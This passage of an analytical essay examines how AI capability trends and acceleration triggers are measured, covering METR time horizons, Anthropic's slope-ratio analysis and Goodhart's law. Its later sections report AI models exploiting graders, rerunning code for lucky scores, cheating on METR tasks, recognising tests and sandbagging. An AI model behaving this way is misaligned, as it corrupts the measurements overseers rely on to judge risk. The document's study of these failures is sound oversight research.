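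Individual horizons are still too imprecise for comparisons over short periods. In a note published a week before the new estimates, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and somewhat less for comparisons between models. If that range is a 95% interval, each horizon has a standard error of about half a doubling. On the trend since 2023, two models released 131 days apart should differ by one doubling, but if their errors are independent, the standard error of that difference would be 0.7 doublings.

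### Exponential growth or levelling off

A test for a change of pace also assumes a shape for normal progress. Steady exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale but a steepening curve when plotted in hours on a linear scale.

In February, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) challenged the view that AI capabilities are growing exponentially, in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out nearly exponential and levels off at a ceiling, to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025. A sigmoid grows fastest at its inflection point, which the best fit put at 6 June 2025, so growth would already have been slowing. The sigmoid's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve.

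That comparison favours the sigmoid. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the horizons themselves, whereas METR fits a line to their logarithms. Ge and colleagues measured both curves' errors in the horizons themselves, so the newest models dominate the sum of squared errors. Missing a three-hour horizon by 10% (18 minutes) adds 324 to that sum, while missing a four-minute horizon by half (2 minutes) adds only 4. The sigmoid also has three adjustable parameters, while the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested both curves on the data used to fit them. They say they aimed to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to make a firm forecast of their own. A version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, has a more definite title but keeps this caveat.

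METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects sigmoid curves because METR has seen no slowdown in the data. It adds that when only the left side of a sigmoid is visible, small differences in the data can lead to very different estimated ceilings. The second objection is stronger because the two sides dispute whether the data show a slowdown.

Later models exceeded the fitted curve. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. METR's time-horizon estimates at the time were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, from August, so an inflection point in June implies a ceiling of roughly three to four and a half hours. METR has since estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and the lower end of its 95% interval for Claude Mythos Preview is 8.5 hours. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16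 hours, but the implied ceiling is far below that limit. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a series based on a different set of machine-learning tasks, also shows no levelling off up to February 2026, with a doubling time of 4.8 months.

These results refute one sigmoid, but progress could still level off. Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that multiplies two sigmoids, one for basic capabilities and one for reasoning. Companies have trained reasoning since 2024 by having AI models work through problems before answering. In the two-sigmoid model, a new technology can keep overall growth nearly exponential after an older one has slowed, but growth stops if no further breakthrough follows. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so results from AI models released in early 2026 could not show which forecast was more accurate. Mythos Preview exceeded both forecasts.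 Extending METR's seven-month doubling from the newest AI model in the paper gives a time horizon of less than five hours for April 2026.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* replies that forecasters often expect a trend to flatten long before it does, citing forecasts of solar power and birth rates. For a trend that nobody understands, the post suggests assuming that it will last about as long again as it already has. This rule gives a 22% chance that AI's current trend ends within two years if the trend began in 2019, and a 50% chance if it began in 2024. The result therefore depends on the start date, as METR's doubling times do.

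Testing each curve on later data is a better way to choose between them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) repeatedly fitted eight curves, none of them a sigmoid, to the early part of a series and measured how well each predicted the next six months. Three of four metrics, including the ECI and the logarithm of METR's horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. The best description was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. A single straight line best fitted the fourth metric, based on WeirdML, but that metric had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

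Epoch cautions that the three accelerating metrics concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's newer evidence in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's data on real internal work that time horizons there grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

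## Finding what caused a change: Anthropic's slope ratio in 2026

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the company's capability scores had begun to rise 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it placed the bend in the trend. Most of that range is above the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which is a doubling. Anthropic still concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, because the policy also requires automation to be a likely cause, and the company judged that people had produced the gains. The decision depended on evidence about the cause, nearly all of which Anthropic holds.

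### The April measurement

To measure the change, Anthropic fitted a line with one bend to the AECI scores of its record-setting models. It did this three times, placing the bend in turn at each of the three models before the newest. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.6, only 61 days before Mythos Preview, the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3.

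Simple arithmetic explains most of this spread. Suppose the newest model scores J points above the old trend line, which has a slope of b points a year, and the bend is T years before that model. A line from the old trend at the bend to the new score then gives

slope ratio = 1 + J / (b × T)

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days later, put Mythos Preview 5.8 points (J) above a line that rises 13.6 points a year (b). With those values, the ratio is 3.6 if the bend is at Opus 4.6 and 2.2 if it is at Opus 4.5. The jump is 5.8 points in both cases, so it is a more stable figure than the ratio. It equals about five months of progress at the old pace.

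Anthropic removed families of benchmarks and groups of models to see whether the ratio held. It also refitted the whole index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it was new. The card says the first check confirmed the ratio's "relative stability", but its conclusion says the size of the bend varied significantly under such changes. It gives no figures for either check, so readers can't tell which description is more accurate.

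The second check is a good idea because it estimates the false-alarm rate from real data, but Anthropic has few record-setting models to run it on. The old trend line in the Opus 4.7 card uses eight. If each refit needs at least three earlier models, the check covers only six releases, including Mythos Preview. Even if nothing had changed, the newest model would show the largest of the six jumps one time in six.

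### Four reasons for ruling out automation

Anthropic accepts that the bend doesn't show what caused it. It gives four reasons, which it calls independent, for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace of the company's progress.

For the first, Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify and confirmed that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. It calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it is least able to support in public, because the research details are commercially sensitive. External reviewers received more detail, but the public can't check the claim. The interviews also cover only the gains that Anthropic could trace to a particular advance. If AI saved staff an hour on each of several hundred experiments, research would go faster, but nobody would credit AI with a breakthrough.

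Anthropic's second reason is that the measurement covers only past progress. Earlier models helped build Mythos Preview, so even if AI caused the bend, those models were responsible. Anyone can check this argument, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that it seems backward, because if weaker models had already sped up research a great deal, a stronger one should speed it up more. The objection is right. Anthropic's point shows that the slope can't measure what Mythos Preview will contribute, which is a reason to be less confident that the model is below the threshold. The point has no bearing on whether AI caused the bend.

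The third reason comes from a survey in which Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them compared with having no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4 times. Anthropic argues that overall progress sped up by less than this, since researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. It estimates that the pace of progress less than doubled, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain of about 40 times.

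Redwood Research gets a very different answer. Its calculation starts from a labour speed-up of L, which means that staff do everything L times as fast, including meetings and thinking. It assumes that two thirds of AI progress comes from better methods and one third from larger training runs, and that faster staff speed up only the methods. With the computing power for experiments held fixed, this gives

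overall speed-up = ⅔ × Lᵃ + ⅓

The exponent a measures how much research depends on labour rather than computing power. Redwood's best guess is 0.55, and it considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table also includes the value of a that would produce Anthropic's figure of 40.

| Exponent a | Overall speed-up if L is 4 | L needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (fits Anthropic's figure) | 1.3 | 39 |
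| 0.3 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 0.55 (Redwood's best guess) | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

If the exponent is 0.7, a true labour speed-up of 4 is enough to cross the threshold. Anthropic's conclusion therefore depends heavily on an exponent that it hasn't published and that nobody has measured well.

Redwood doesn't think the threshold was crossed either, because it doubts the figure of 4. Its low-confidence guess for the true labour speed-up is about 1.55, which corresponds to an overall speed-up of 1.2 under the formula. Anthropic reaches the same conclusion while taking a large productivity gain seriously, because it assumes that little of the gain reaches overall progress. Redwood assumes that much more of a gain would reach overall progress, but thinks the gain is small.

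The survey can't settle which of them is right. According to the Opus 4.7 card, it was an informal, opt-in poll on Slack with 130 responses. Respondents chose from fixed options after reading an example that used a gain of 1.25 times, which may have influenced their answers. Anthropic cautions against treating quick reactions to such a question as reliable figures. It is also unclear what the respondents were estimating. An engineer may finish this week's tasks four times faster than she could by hand, but she might never have done some of them without AI. Redwood wants companies to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it, and ideally to have a third party run the survey.

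The fourth reason is that when Anthropic followed up early claims of major contributions by the model, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic doesn't say how many claims it examined, and outsiders can't repeat the exercise. It acknowledges that it mostly followed up positive claims, and the most impressive early reports of anything tend to look weaker when checked, as record benchmark scores do. A fair test would also have examined a random sample of projects on which nobody had claimed that the AI contributed much.

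These reasons are less independent than Anthropic suggests. The first, third and fourth all rely on what its own staff report about their work, and the second doesn't address the cause. They do point the same way, and the interviews are fairly persuasive for a trend that bent before Mythos Preview existed, because its researchers would have found it hard to miss an AI contribution large enough to double the company's pace.

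Anthropic's main reason for its decision, separate from the four, was that daily use suggested Mythos Preview was not close to being able to replace its research staff. That ability is a second way for a model to reach the threshold in Anthropic's policy. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer made this qualitative judgement. Anthropic admits that the basis for it is hard to show to others, because the model does so well on tasks defined clearly enough to serve as tests. In a separate survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its supporting software. Anthropic suspected that following up with respondents would lower those numbers, as it had for the previous model, but did not do so. It reported less confidence in its conclusion than for any earlier model.

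### The models after Mythos Preview

A lasting acceleration and a single jump would lead to different scores for later models. If the pace had doubled for good, each new record should be further above the old line than the one before, whereas after a single jump, new records should stay at a constant height above it.

| Model | Position relative to the old trend | Did Anthropic count it as a record? |
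|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 5.8 points above | Yes |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.0 point above, within the error | No |
| Opus 4.8 | On the trend | No |
| Mythos 5 | Above, by about as much as Mythos Preview | Yes |
| Opus 5 | Above | No |

Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 added little evidence on the question. Both scored below Mythos Preview, so the record rule excluded them, and Anthropic reported that the slope ratios were unchanged for Opus 4.8. Any model that scored below the record would have left the ratios unchanged, however fast Anthropic was improving its smaller models. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic carried over its April conclusions and ran no new staff survey.

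Comparing the two models helped to explain the jump. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, noted that Opus 4.7 was almost exactly on the old line and attributed Mythos Preview's lead to its larger size. On this account, Anthropic's methods had been improving at the usual pace, and the jump came from training a bigger model. Training a bigger model is neither automation nor, strictly speaking, one of the human research advances that Anthropic credits, although better methods could also have contributed.

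Mythos 5 came out in June, nine weeks after Mythos Preview, and was the first real test of whether the faster pace would last. It scored 161.3, compared with 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview on the same fit of the index. Subtracting the score published in April, about 161, would have left out almost all of the gain. The 2.4-point gain equals 13.8 points a year, close to the old slope of 13.6. Anthropic concluded that the old trend had continued after one upward shift, and called the result inconsistent with compounding acceleration.

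The result fits that account very well, but it is weak evidence against a doubling. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 2.7 points for the difference between the two models, if their errors are independent. At double the old pace, Mythos 5 should have gained 4.7 points, which is 2.3 more than it did and less than one standard error away. At 4.3 times the old pace, the top of the April range, it should have gained about 10 points. That pace is therefore very unlikely to have lasted, but a lasting doubling remains possible.

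### Why Anthropic left out the highest score

Opus 5 followed in July with the highest score Anthropic had measured. Under the method Anthropic described in April, the model should have counted as a record, but the company left it out of the trend, describing its score as statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's.

That description is accurate, but Anthropic didn't apply the same standard in June, when it counted Mythos 5 as a record even though its interval and Mythos Preview's also overlap for most of their length. One protein-design trial gives better grounds for ranking Opus 5 below Mythos 5. Each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a campaign with 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and none in another, because it got stuck checking its own work. A capability index made of short tests would probably miss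 a weakness like this. Still, a developer has some control over the trend if it can decide whether a score counts after seeing it.

In this case the decision didn't make progress look slower. The next table shows the slope ratio for each model, with the bend fixed at Opus 4.6. The results are approximate because this original calculation combines the line from the Opus 4.7 card with score gains from later cards.

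| Newest model included | Days since Opus 4.6 | Points above the old line | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 61 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Mythos 5 | 124 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| Opus 5 | 169 | 5.0 | 1.8 |

Including Opus 5 would have lowered the ratio from 2.3 to 1.8. It came 45 days after Mythos 5 and scored only 0.8 points more, while the old pace would have added 1.7. Fitting a line to all three models, instead of just the last, would give a ratio of 2.1. The table also shows that after a single jump, the ratio starts high and falls with every later model, even if scores keep rising at the old pace, because the same jump is spread over more time. A regulator who saw 3.6 in April and 1.8 in July might think that progress had sped up and then slowed again.

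Anthropic places the bends at the three models before the latest one, so counting Opus 5 would also have moved them. After three more records, none of the bends would come before the Mythos Preview jump, and the fast period would become part of the baseline.

Opus 5 weakens the explanation that size alone produced the jump, because it was the first Opus model to score above the old trend. Opus 4.8 had scored 2.8 points below Mythos Preview, whereas Opus 5 scored about 3 points above it, although the two comparisons used different sets of benchmarks. Anthropic calls the evidence inconclusive and doesn't read it as a further change of slope. The company may have applied what it learned from building the Mythos models to the Opus line, but faster progress within the Opus line would look the same on the index.

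### Internal measures and outside reviews

By the summer, Anthropic was relying less on the slope and more on internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research. These combine productivity estimates with data on how staff use the models and what they produce. Anthropic publishes few of these measures, for competitive reasons. In the Mythos 5 card, it judged that the speed-up was "well short" of a sustained doubling caused by AI. The Opus 5 card uses nearly the same sentence but omits "well". Outsiders cannot tell whether that change matters, because there is no published series to check it against. According to both cards, the speed-up is mainly in engineering rather than research judgement.

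The word "sustained" also makes the test stricter than the policy's, which states no minimum duration. Similarly, the question in the policy is whether acceleration "likely" relates to automation, while the question in the cards is whether the company can observe a doubling attributable to AI. A company unsure of the cause could answer yes to the first and no to the second.

In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. The February figure partly supports Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, because most of the work on that model came before Claude led any noticeable share of research. The support is only partial because AI can help a great deal with work that a person leads.

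The August figure is harder to convert into a pace. Suppose the 26% refers to the time people would have needed for the work, all the work is necessary, and Claude does its share instantly. The remaining 74% would still take as long as before, so research would go at most 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The true speedup could be higher if Claude also speeds up the work that people lead, or lower if much of what Claude leads is extra work of little value. Redwood Research makes a similar point about all measures of the share of work that AI does, and adds that companies can define the share in several ways.

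Anthropic also found that hardware had affected one of its research tests, in which a model tries to make a small language model train faster. The result depends on the processor used, which Anthropic had not held constant in earlier runs. When it retested recent models on a fixed processor, Mythos Preview's speed-up rose from 42 times to 61 times, and Mythos 5 reached 70 times. Compared with Mythos Preview's old figure, Mythos 5 would have appeared 64% better, but on the same hardware it was 14% better.

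The evaluator METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release, and Anthropic quotes from METR's report. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities with these tasks. It judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and described the results as consistent with roughly on-trend progress. But Anthropic had given METR a small amount of unpublished evidence that supported the on-trend reading, so METR's conclusion is not a fully independent confirmation. METR called its evaluation preliminary and said a more confident one would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

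An external partner's test of Mythos Preview gives evidence of ability but not of pace. The partner gave the model an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution required five key insights. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview found four of them and Opus 4.6 found two. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find and test those four. However, unlike much AI research, the problem was well defined and gave quick feedback.

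The blogger thezvi complains in *Claude Opus 5* that the formal tests of autonomy are saturated and that Anthropic is "going on vibes". That fairly describes the company's judgement about replacing researchers, although Anthropic has supported it with many published examples of its models' mistakes. In one, Mythos 5 told a user that a software release looked healthy after checking for only one type of error. Such examples show that a model can't yet replace a careful engineer, but it could still be speeding up a team of careful engineers considerably.

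### Detecting a change and explaining it

Anthropic uses the slope mainly to rule out acceleration. It reasons that if overall progress hasn't sped up, AI can't have sped it up. If progress has sped up, the company investigates why. This reasoning works only if everything else that drives progress stays the same. If a company's computing power grew more slowly, or good ideas became harder to find, AI could be adding a great deal without changing the slope. An unchanged slope is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears, even apart from measurement error.

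With more benchmarks matched in difficulty to the newest models, and more models after the bend, Anthropic could tell whether its pace had doubled. But even a perfectly measured jump of 5.8 points could have come from a larger model, a human discovery, or thousands of hours of AI assistance. Choosing between these explanations requires estimating how fast the same people would have progressed with the same computing power and no AI.

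Records of other inputs can help narrow down the cause. If Anthropic gave reviewers the computing power behind each model, they could see whether Mythos Preview was above the trend for its size as well as for its date. The timing of AI use also helps, because a cause has to come before its effect. A more direct test would be to randomly assign similar research projects to teams with the newest model or an older one and compare how long they take. This would replace the survey's figure of 4 with a measured one, but it could slow the teams using the older model, which is a problem for a company in a race. It would also measure only the speed of individual projects, so someone would still have to estimate how much of the gain reaches overall progress.

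## What gaming a metric is, and how triggers on trends invite it

Developers and models can end up distorting the metrics that others use to judge them. Developers win customers with high scores but may face costly safeguards if scores rise fast, and training rewards models for scoring well. Most of the errors described so far would occur even without these incentives.

### What counts as gaming

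Gaming, as defined earlier, has two conditions: the metric moves without a matching change in the underlying quantity, and the conduct happens because someone uses the metric for rewards or decisions. One way to check the second condition is to ask whether the conduct would have happened if nobody had used the metric that way. A model can meet this condition without intending to deceive anyone, for example if it learned to exploit scoring bugs because training rewarded high scores.

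| Case | Does the score move without a matching change? | Would it have happened if nobody used the score? | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer fixes a weakness in long programs, and the model solves more tasks | No | Perhaps | Honest improvement |
| Test items enter the training data by accident | Yes | Yes | Systematic shift |
| The same model solves 61 tasks and then 64 | Yes | Yes | Noise |
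| A developer reruns the test until the model solves 64, and reports only that run | Yes | No | Gaming |
| A developer trains on near-copies of the test items to climb a ranking | Yes | No | Gaming |

An accident can inflate a score as much as deliberate cheating can. According to *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 disclosed that several standard benchmarks had inadvertently entered the training data. Such a leak causes a systematic shift in the score, and it would become gaming if a developer discovered it and kept advertising the score.

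It is harder to tell whether a developer is gaming a benchmark when it trains a model intensively on the kind of task the benchmark contains. Suppose this training raises the model's score by 12 points. If the model also gains 10 points on new problems from other sources, the improvement is mostly real, even if the developer only wanted a better score. If it gains only 3 points on the new problems, the other 9 points on the benchmark don't reflect a matching improvement, and they count as gaming if the developer's aim was to raise the score.

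Sometimes the new skill is real but narrow. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes an experiment with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. Raising the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks the Arena's rankings, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. The model really improved if the metric is meant to measure how much Arena users like its answers, but most of the gain doesn't reflect a real improvement if the metric is meant to measure general quality. An evaluator can't tell how much of the gain is real without first stating what the metric is meant to measure.

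A rate trigger on a broad index has the same problem. If a company moves its training effort towards skills that the index covers well, the index will rise faster even though the company's overall progress hasn't sped up.

Preparing a model for a test can also make its score more accurate. If a model gets the answers right but loses 5 points for formatting them wrongly, training it to use the right format removes a systematic error in its score. The series of scores still jumps by 5 points, so an analyst who doesn't know about the change will overestimate the pace of progress.

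### The four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional form occurs whenever someone selects on a noisy score. For example, a hospital might buy the model with the highest score on a medical test. If true ability and measurement error both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 2 points across the models on offer, the correction for luck described earlier halves any lead. A model that scores 6 points above average is then probably only 3 points better than average. The hospital will be disappointed, even though nobody tried to influence the test.

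This is the winner's curse again. Xu and colleagues estimated that the top score was more than one percentage point too high on 7 of the 14 benchmarks they examined. On SWE-bench Verified, two models share first place. When Xu and colleagues re-ranked the models on repeated random samples of the tasks, these two came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the samples, while the third-place model came first in 26.4%.

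Manheim and Garrabrant write that this form "cannot be avoided". *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as apparently the easiest form to beat, using Bayesian statistics. These views are compatible because the Bayesian correction for luck lowers the lead the hospital should expect from 6 points to 3, but can't identify which model is really the best.

The correction also depends on the errors following a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of pushing a metric further depends on how often the gap between metric and goal is extremely large. They distinguish a weak version of Goodhart's law, in which pushing further is useless, from a strong version, in which it does harm. Extreme gaps make the strong version more likely.

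A bug in a scoring program can create such a gap. Suppose valid solutions make a program up to 20 times faster, but one submission in a thousand triggers a timing bug and appears to make it 10,000 times faster. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring of 10 submissions has about a 1% chance of choosing one that triggered the bug. With 5,000 submissions, the chance is more than 99%, so the extra search almost certainly replaces a useful program with a worthless one.

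In the extremal form, scores rise beyond the range in which people learned what they meant. Anthropic's automated research tasks are an example. A model that failed them couldn't speed up research much, so low scores were informative. Claude Mythos Preview passed the thresholds equivalent to eight hours of expert work on every task, and the 40-hour thresholds on two thirds of them. Yet Anthropic also describes a session in which a user caught four factual errors in a tutorial the model had written, even though the user had twice asked it to check its facts. At this level, a higher score is weak evidence that a model can do a researcher's job.

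In the causal form, someone changes the metric directly and breaks its link with the goal. For example, a developer may notice that its more careful agents ask for permission more often, and then instruct every agent to ask before every step. Requests for permission go up, but the agents are no more careful, and users may start approving requests without reading them.

The adversarial form involves another party with its own goals. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency learned that Volkswagen had installed software that detected emissions tests and changed how the cars ran during them. Gasser and colleagues worry about an AI equivalent, in which a developer deliberately builds a model that behaves differently during tests.

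Gaming is mostly adversarial, but a party gaming a metric can also use any of the other three forms. For example, someone who reruns a test to get a lucky score is deliberately using the regressional form.

### What developers have done

The best-documented case is in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which covers 243 models and about two million Arena comparisons. The Arena let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and then publish only one score. Between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard, and Google had 10. Meta had 43 in total, including those on the Arena's leaderboard for image tasks.

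The researchers couldn't see the scores of these private versions, so they measured the benefit of private testing with their own models. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The published intervals extend about 21 points either way, so noise alone easily explains the difference. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, and part of that difference is probably real.

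The intervals in these results imply a standard error of about 11 points. If a developer tested 27 equally good versions and published the best score, that score would be roughly 22 points too high on average, by luck alone. The paper's simulations give larger gains, but its figures conflict, with about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Any gain beyond luck has to come from real differences between the versions. Choosing a version because people really prefer it is an honest improvement, at least in what the Arena measures.

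LMArena, which operates the Arena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, thanking the researchers and promising improvements. It disputed the claim that testing before release could add 100 points. It also put the share of open models at 40.9% instead of 8.8%, because the lower figure left out models such as Llama and Gemma. In another reply, which the blogger Willison quotes, it said it publishes only the score of the model that a developer releases. Willison was disappointed because this skips over the paper's main point. If a developer releases a version because it scored well in private, its score still includes the luck that got it chosen, unless the score is based only on votes collected after the choice.

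By September 2025, LMArena was restricting the leaderboard to generally available models and logging changes to its method. The restriction prevents a developer from ranking a special version that customers can't use, but the developer can still choose which candidate to make available. Manipulated votes can also distort the Arena, and *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) cites several studies of them.

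The evidence shows that Meta tested many versions privately and that this can inflate scores, but not how much of Meta's published score was luck or why Meta tested so many versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* accepts that there are valid reasons for private testing, which lets the Arena's users try models still in development and keeps those models anonymous before release.

Developers can also influence a trend through their choice of test settings. One of Anthropic's research tasks records the largest speed-up a model achieves on a piece of code. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard software and 427-fold with an experimental version, while Mythos Preview achieved 399-fold. The newer model looks about twice as good as Opus 4.6 by the first figure and slightly worse by the second. Anthropic published and labelled both figures, so this isn't gaming, but a developer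 that published only one could have chosen which trend to show.

The choice of benchmarks works the same way. Anthropic says it built its capability index from the benchmarks it regularly tracks, and acknowledges that this is a form of selection. Using an existing set gives a company less freedom than choosing one after seeing the results.

### What models have done

Models can raise their scores by exploiting the program that grades them. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found two exploits that it hadn't seen before in these evaluations. In one, the model made a training program look faster than it was. In the other, it used the grader's test data to prepare a forecast. Anthropic excluded the invalid trials from its results, and people checked every trial that produced a top score.

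Exploits like these can determine whether a trend appears. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software, but it didn't publish the rate. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better result. This definition is close to that of gaming, but it doesn't depend on why the model cheated.

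METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways. The last column of the table is an original calculation, based on METR's January estimate of about 3.6 hours for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025.

| How METR treated cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval | Doubling time since GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | About 6 months |
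| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | About 2.5 months |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Under 2 months |

OpenAI's progress looks slower than METR's trend since 2023, which has a doubling time of about 4.3 months, if cheating counts as failure, and more than twice as fast as the trend if it counts as success. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos Preview.

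None of the three methods gives the right answer. Counting a cheating attempt as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as a failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows. Gaming can therefore make a capability score too low as well as too high. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data on several of the long tasks METR most needed. The amount of cheating may also depend on how METR worded its prompts and instructions.

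METR didn't consider any of the figures robust. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. That is a reasonable judgement about the model, but nobody can use it as evidence that the trend has continued, because METR assumed the trend in making it.

A model can also exploit noise without breaking the test's rules. In the Mythos Preview session mentioned earlier, the model reran identical code and recorded a lucky time as a new best. It gave many of its roughly 160 extra experiments names such as "grind" and "finalgrind", and planned one batch of eight runs "to get a lucky low".

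The recorded time was about 1.4%, or two standard deviations, below the stable median. In 100 runs of identical code, there is a 90% chance that at least one will be that fast by luck. More runs would have left the median about the same, but the best time tends to keep improving, so a model that reruns its code more often will look better on any test that counts only the best result. The session meets the definition of gaming if the model kept going because it expected the user to judge it by the record, and its stated aim of "a new record" suggests that it did. Anthropic found the session in reports from everyday use, so it isn't evidence that any published score was wrong.

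Evaluation awareness can distort safety metrics even when the scoring is perfect. Suppose an agent commits 10 unauthorised actions per 1,000 runs in ordinary use but none when it recognises a test. If it recognises 40% of tests, the measured rate is 6 per 1,000. If its successor behaves the same in ordinary use but recognises 70% of tests, the measured rate halves to 3 per 1,000, although users are no safer.

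Sandbagging has a similar effect on tests of dangerous capabilities. If a new model deliberately fails questions it could answer, the score rises too slowly or falls, and a rate trigger may not fire. A model that recognises a test is gaming it only if it behaves differently because of what depends on the result.

The evidence that models are aware of being tested is stronger than the evidence that this awareness affects trends. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the test environment and had substantial awareness of its situation. The dip in Anthropic's biology trials, discussed earlier, is only a possible example of such an effect. An improving safety metric can also be hard to interpret. METR warns that it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less in tests, because those models may have learned to avoid detection.

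Running a benchmark doesn't change a model's weights, so Gasser and colleagues' claim that models learn from an evaluation while it is still going on is misleading for most tests. A model can adapt to what it sees within a single session, but lasting adaptation usually requires further training, which the developer controls. Gasser and colleagues are right that nobody needs to instruct a model to game a test, since rewarding high scores can be enough.

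### What is special about rate triggers

A level trigger depends on one score, while a rate trigger depends on two scores, two dates and a baseline, all of which a company can influence. Most changes a company might make to them also have ordinary explanations, such as a delayed launch or a better set of benchmarks.

In the following example, the baseline is 15 points a year. The trigger compares a company's newest model with its most recent record-setting model that is at least three months older, and fires if the score has risen at twice the baseline rate. The company released a model that scored 145 on 1 September and one that scored 150 on 1 January. By late April it has a model that scores 161.

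| What the company does | Gain and time that the rule compares | Ratio to baseline | Does the trigger fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches on 1 May | 11 points in 4 months | 2.2 | Yes |
| Launches three weeks later | 11 points in 4.7 months | 1.9 | No |
| Launches an early version with a score of 155 on 1 February, then the full model on 1 May | 10 points in 5 months, then 6 points in 3 months | 1.6 both times | No |
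| Gets the baseline raised to 17 points a year, then launches on 1 May | 11 points in 4 months | 1.9 | No |
| Revises the index so that the new model scores 159, then launches on 1 May | 9 points in 4 months | 1.8 | No |

The company has the same model in every row. A level trigger at 160 would fire in all of them except the last.

Delaying the release is the simplest method. To keep the ratio below two, the company needs a gap longer than the gain divided by twice the baseline. That is 11/30 of a year, or 134 days, so a delay of about two weeks is enough. The company's own researchers can use the model during the delay, which defeats the purpose of a trigger meant to detect AI speeding up research. Anterola and colleagues warn that companies could delay a release for this reason, and suggest that outside audits may then be necessary.

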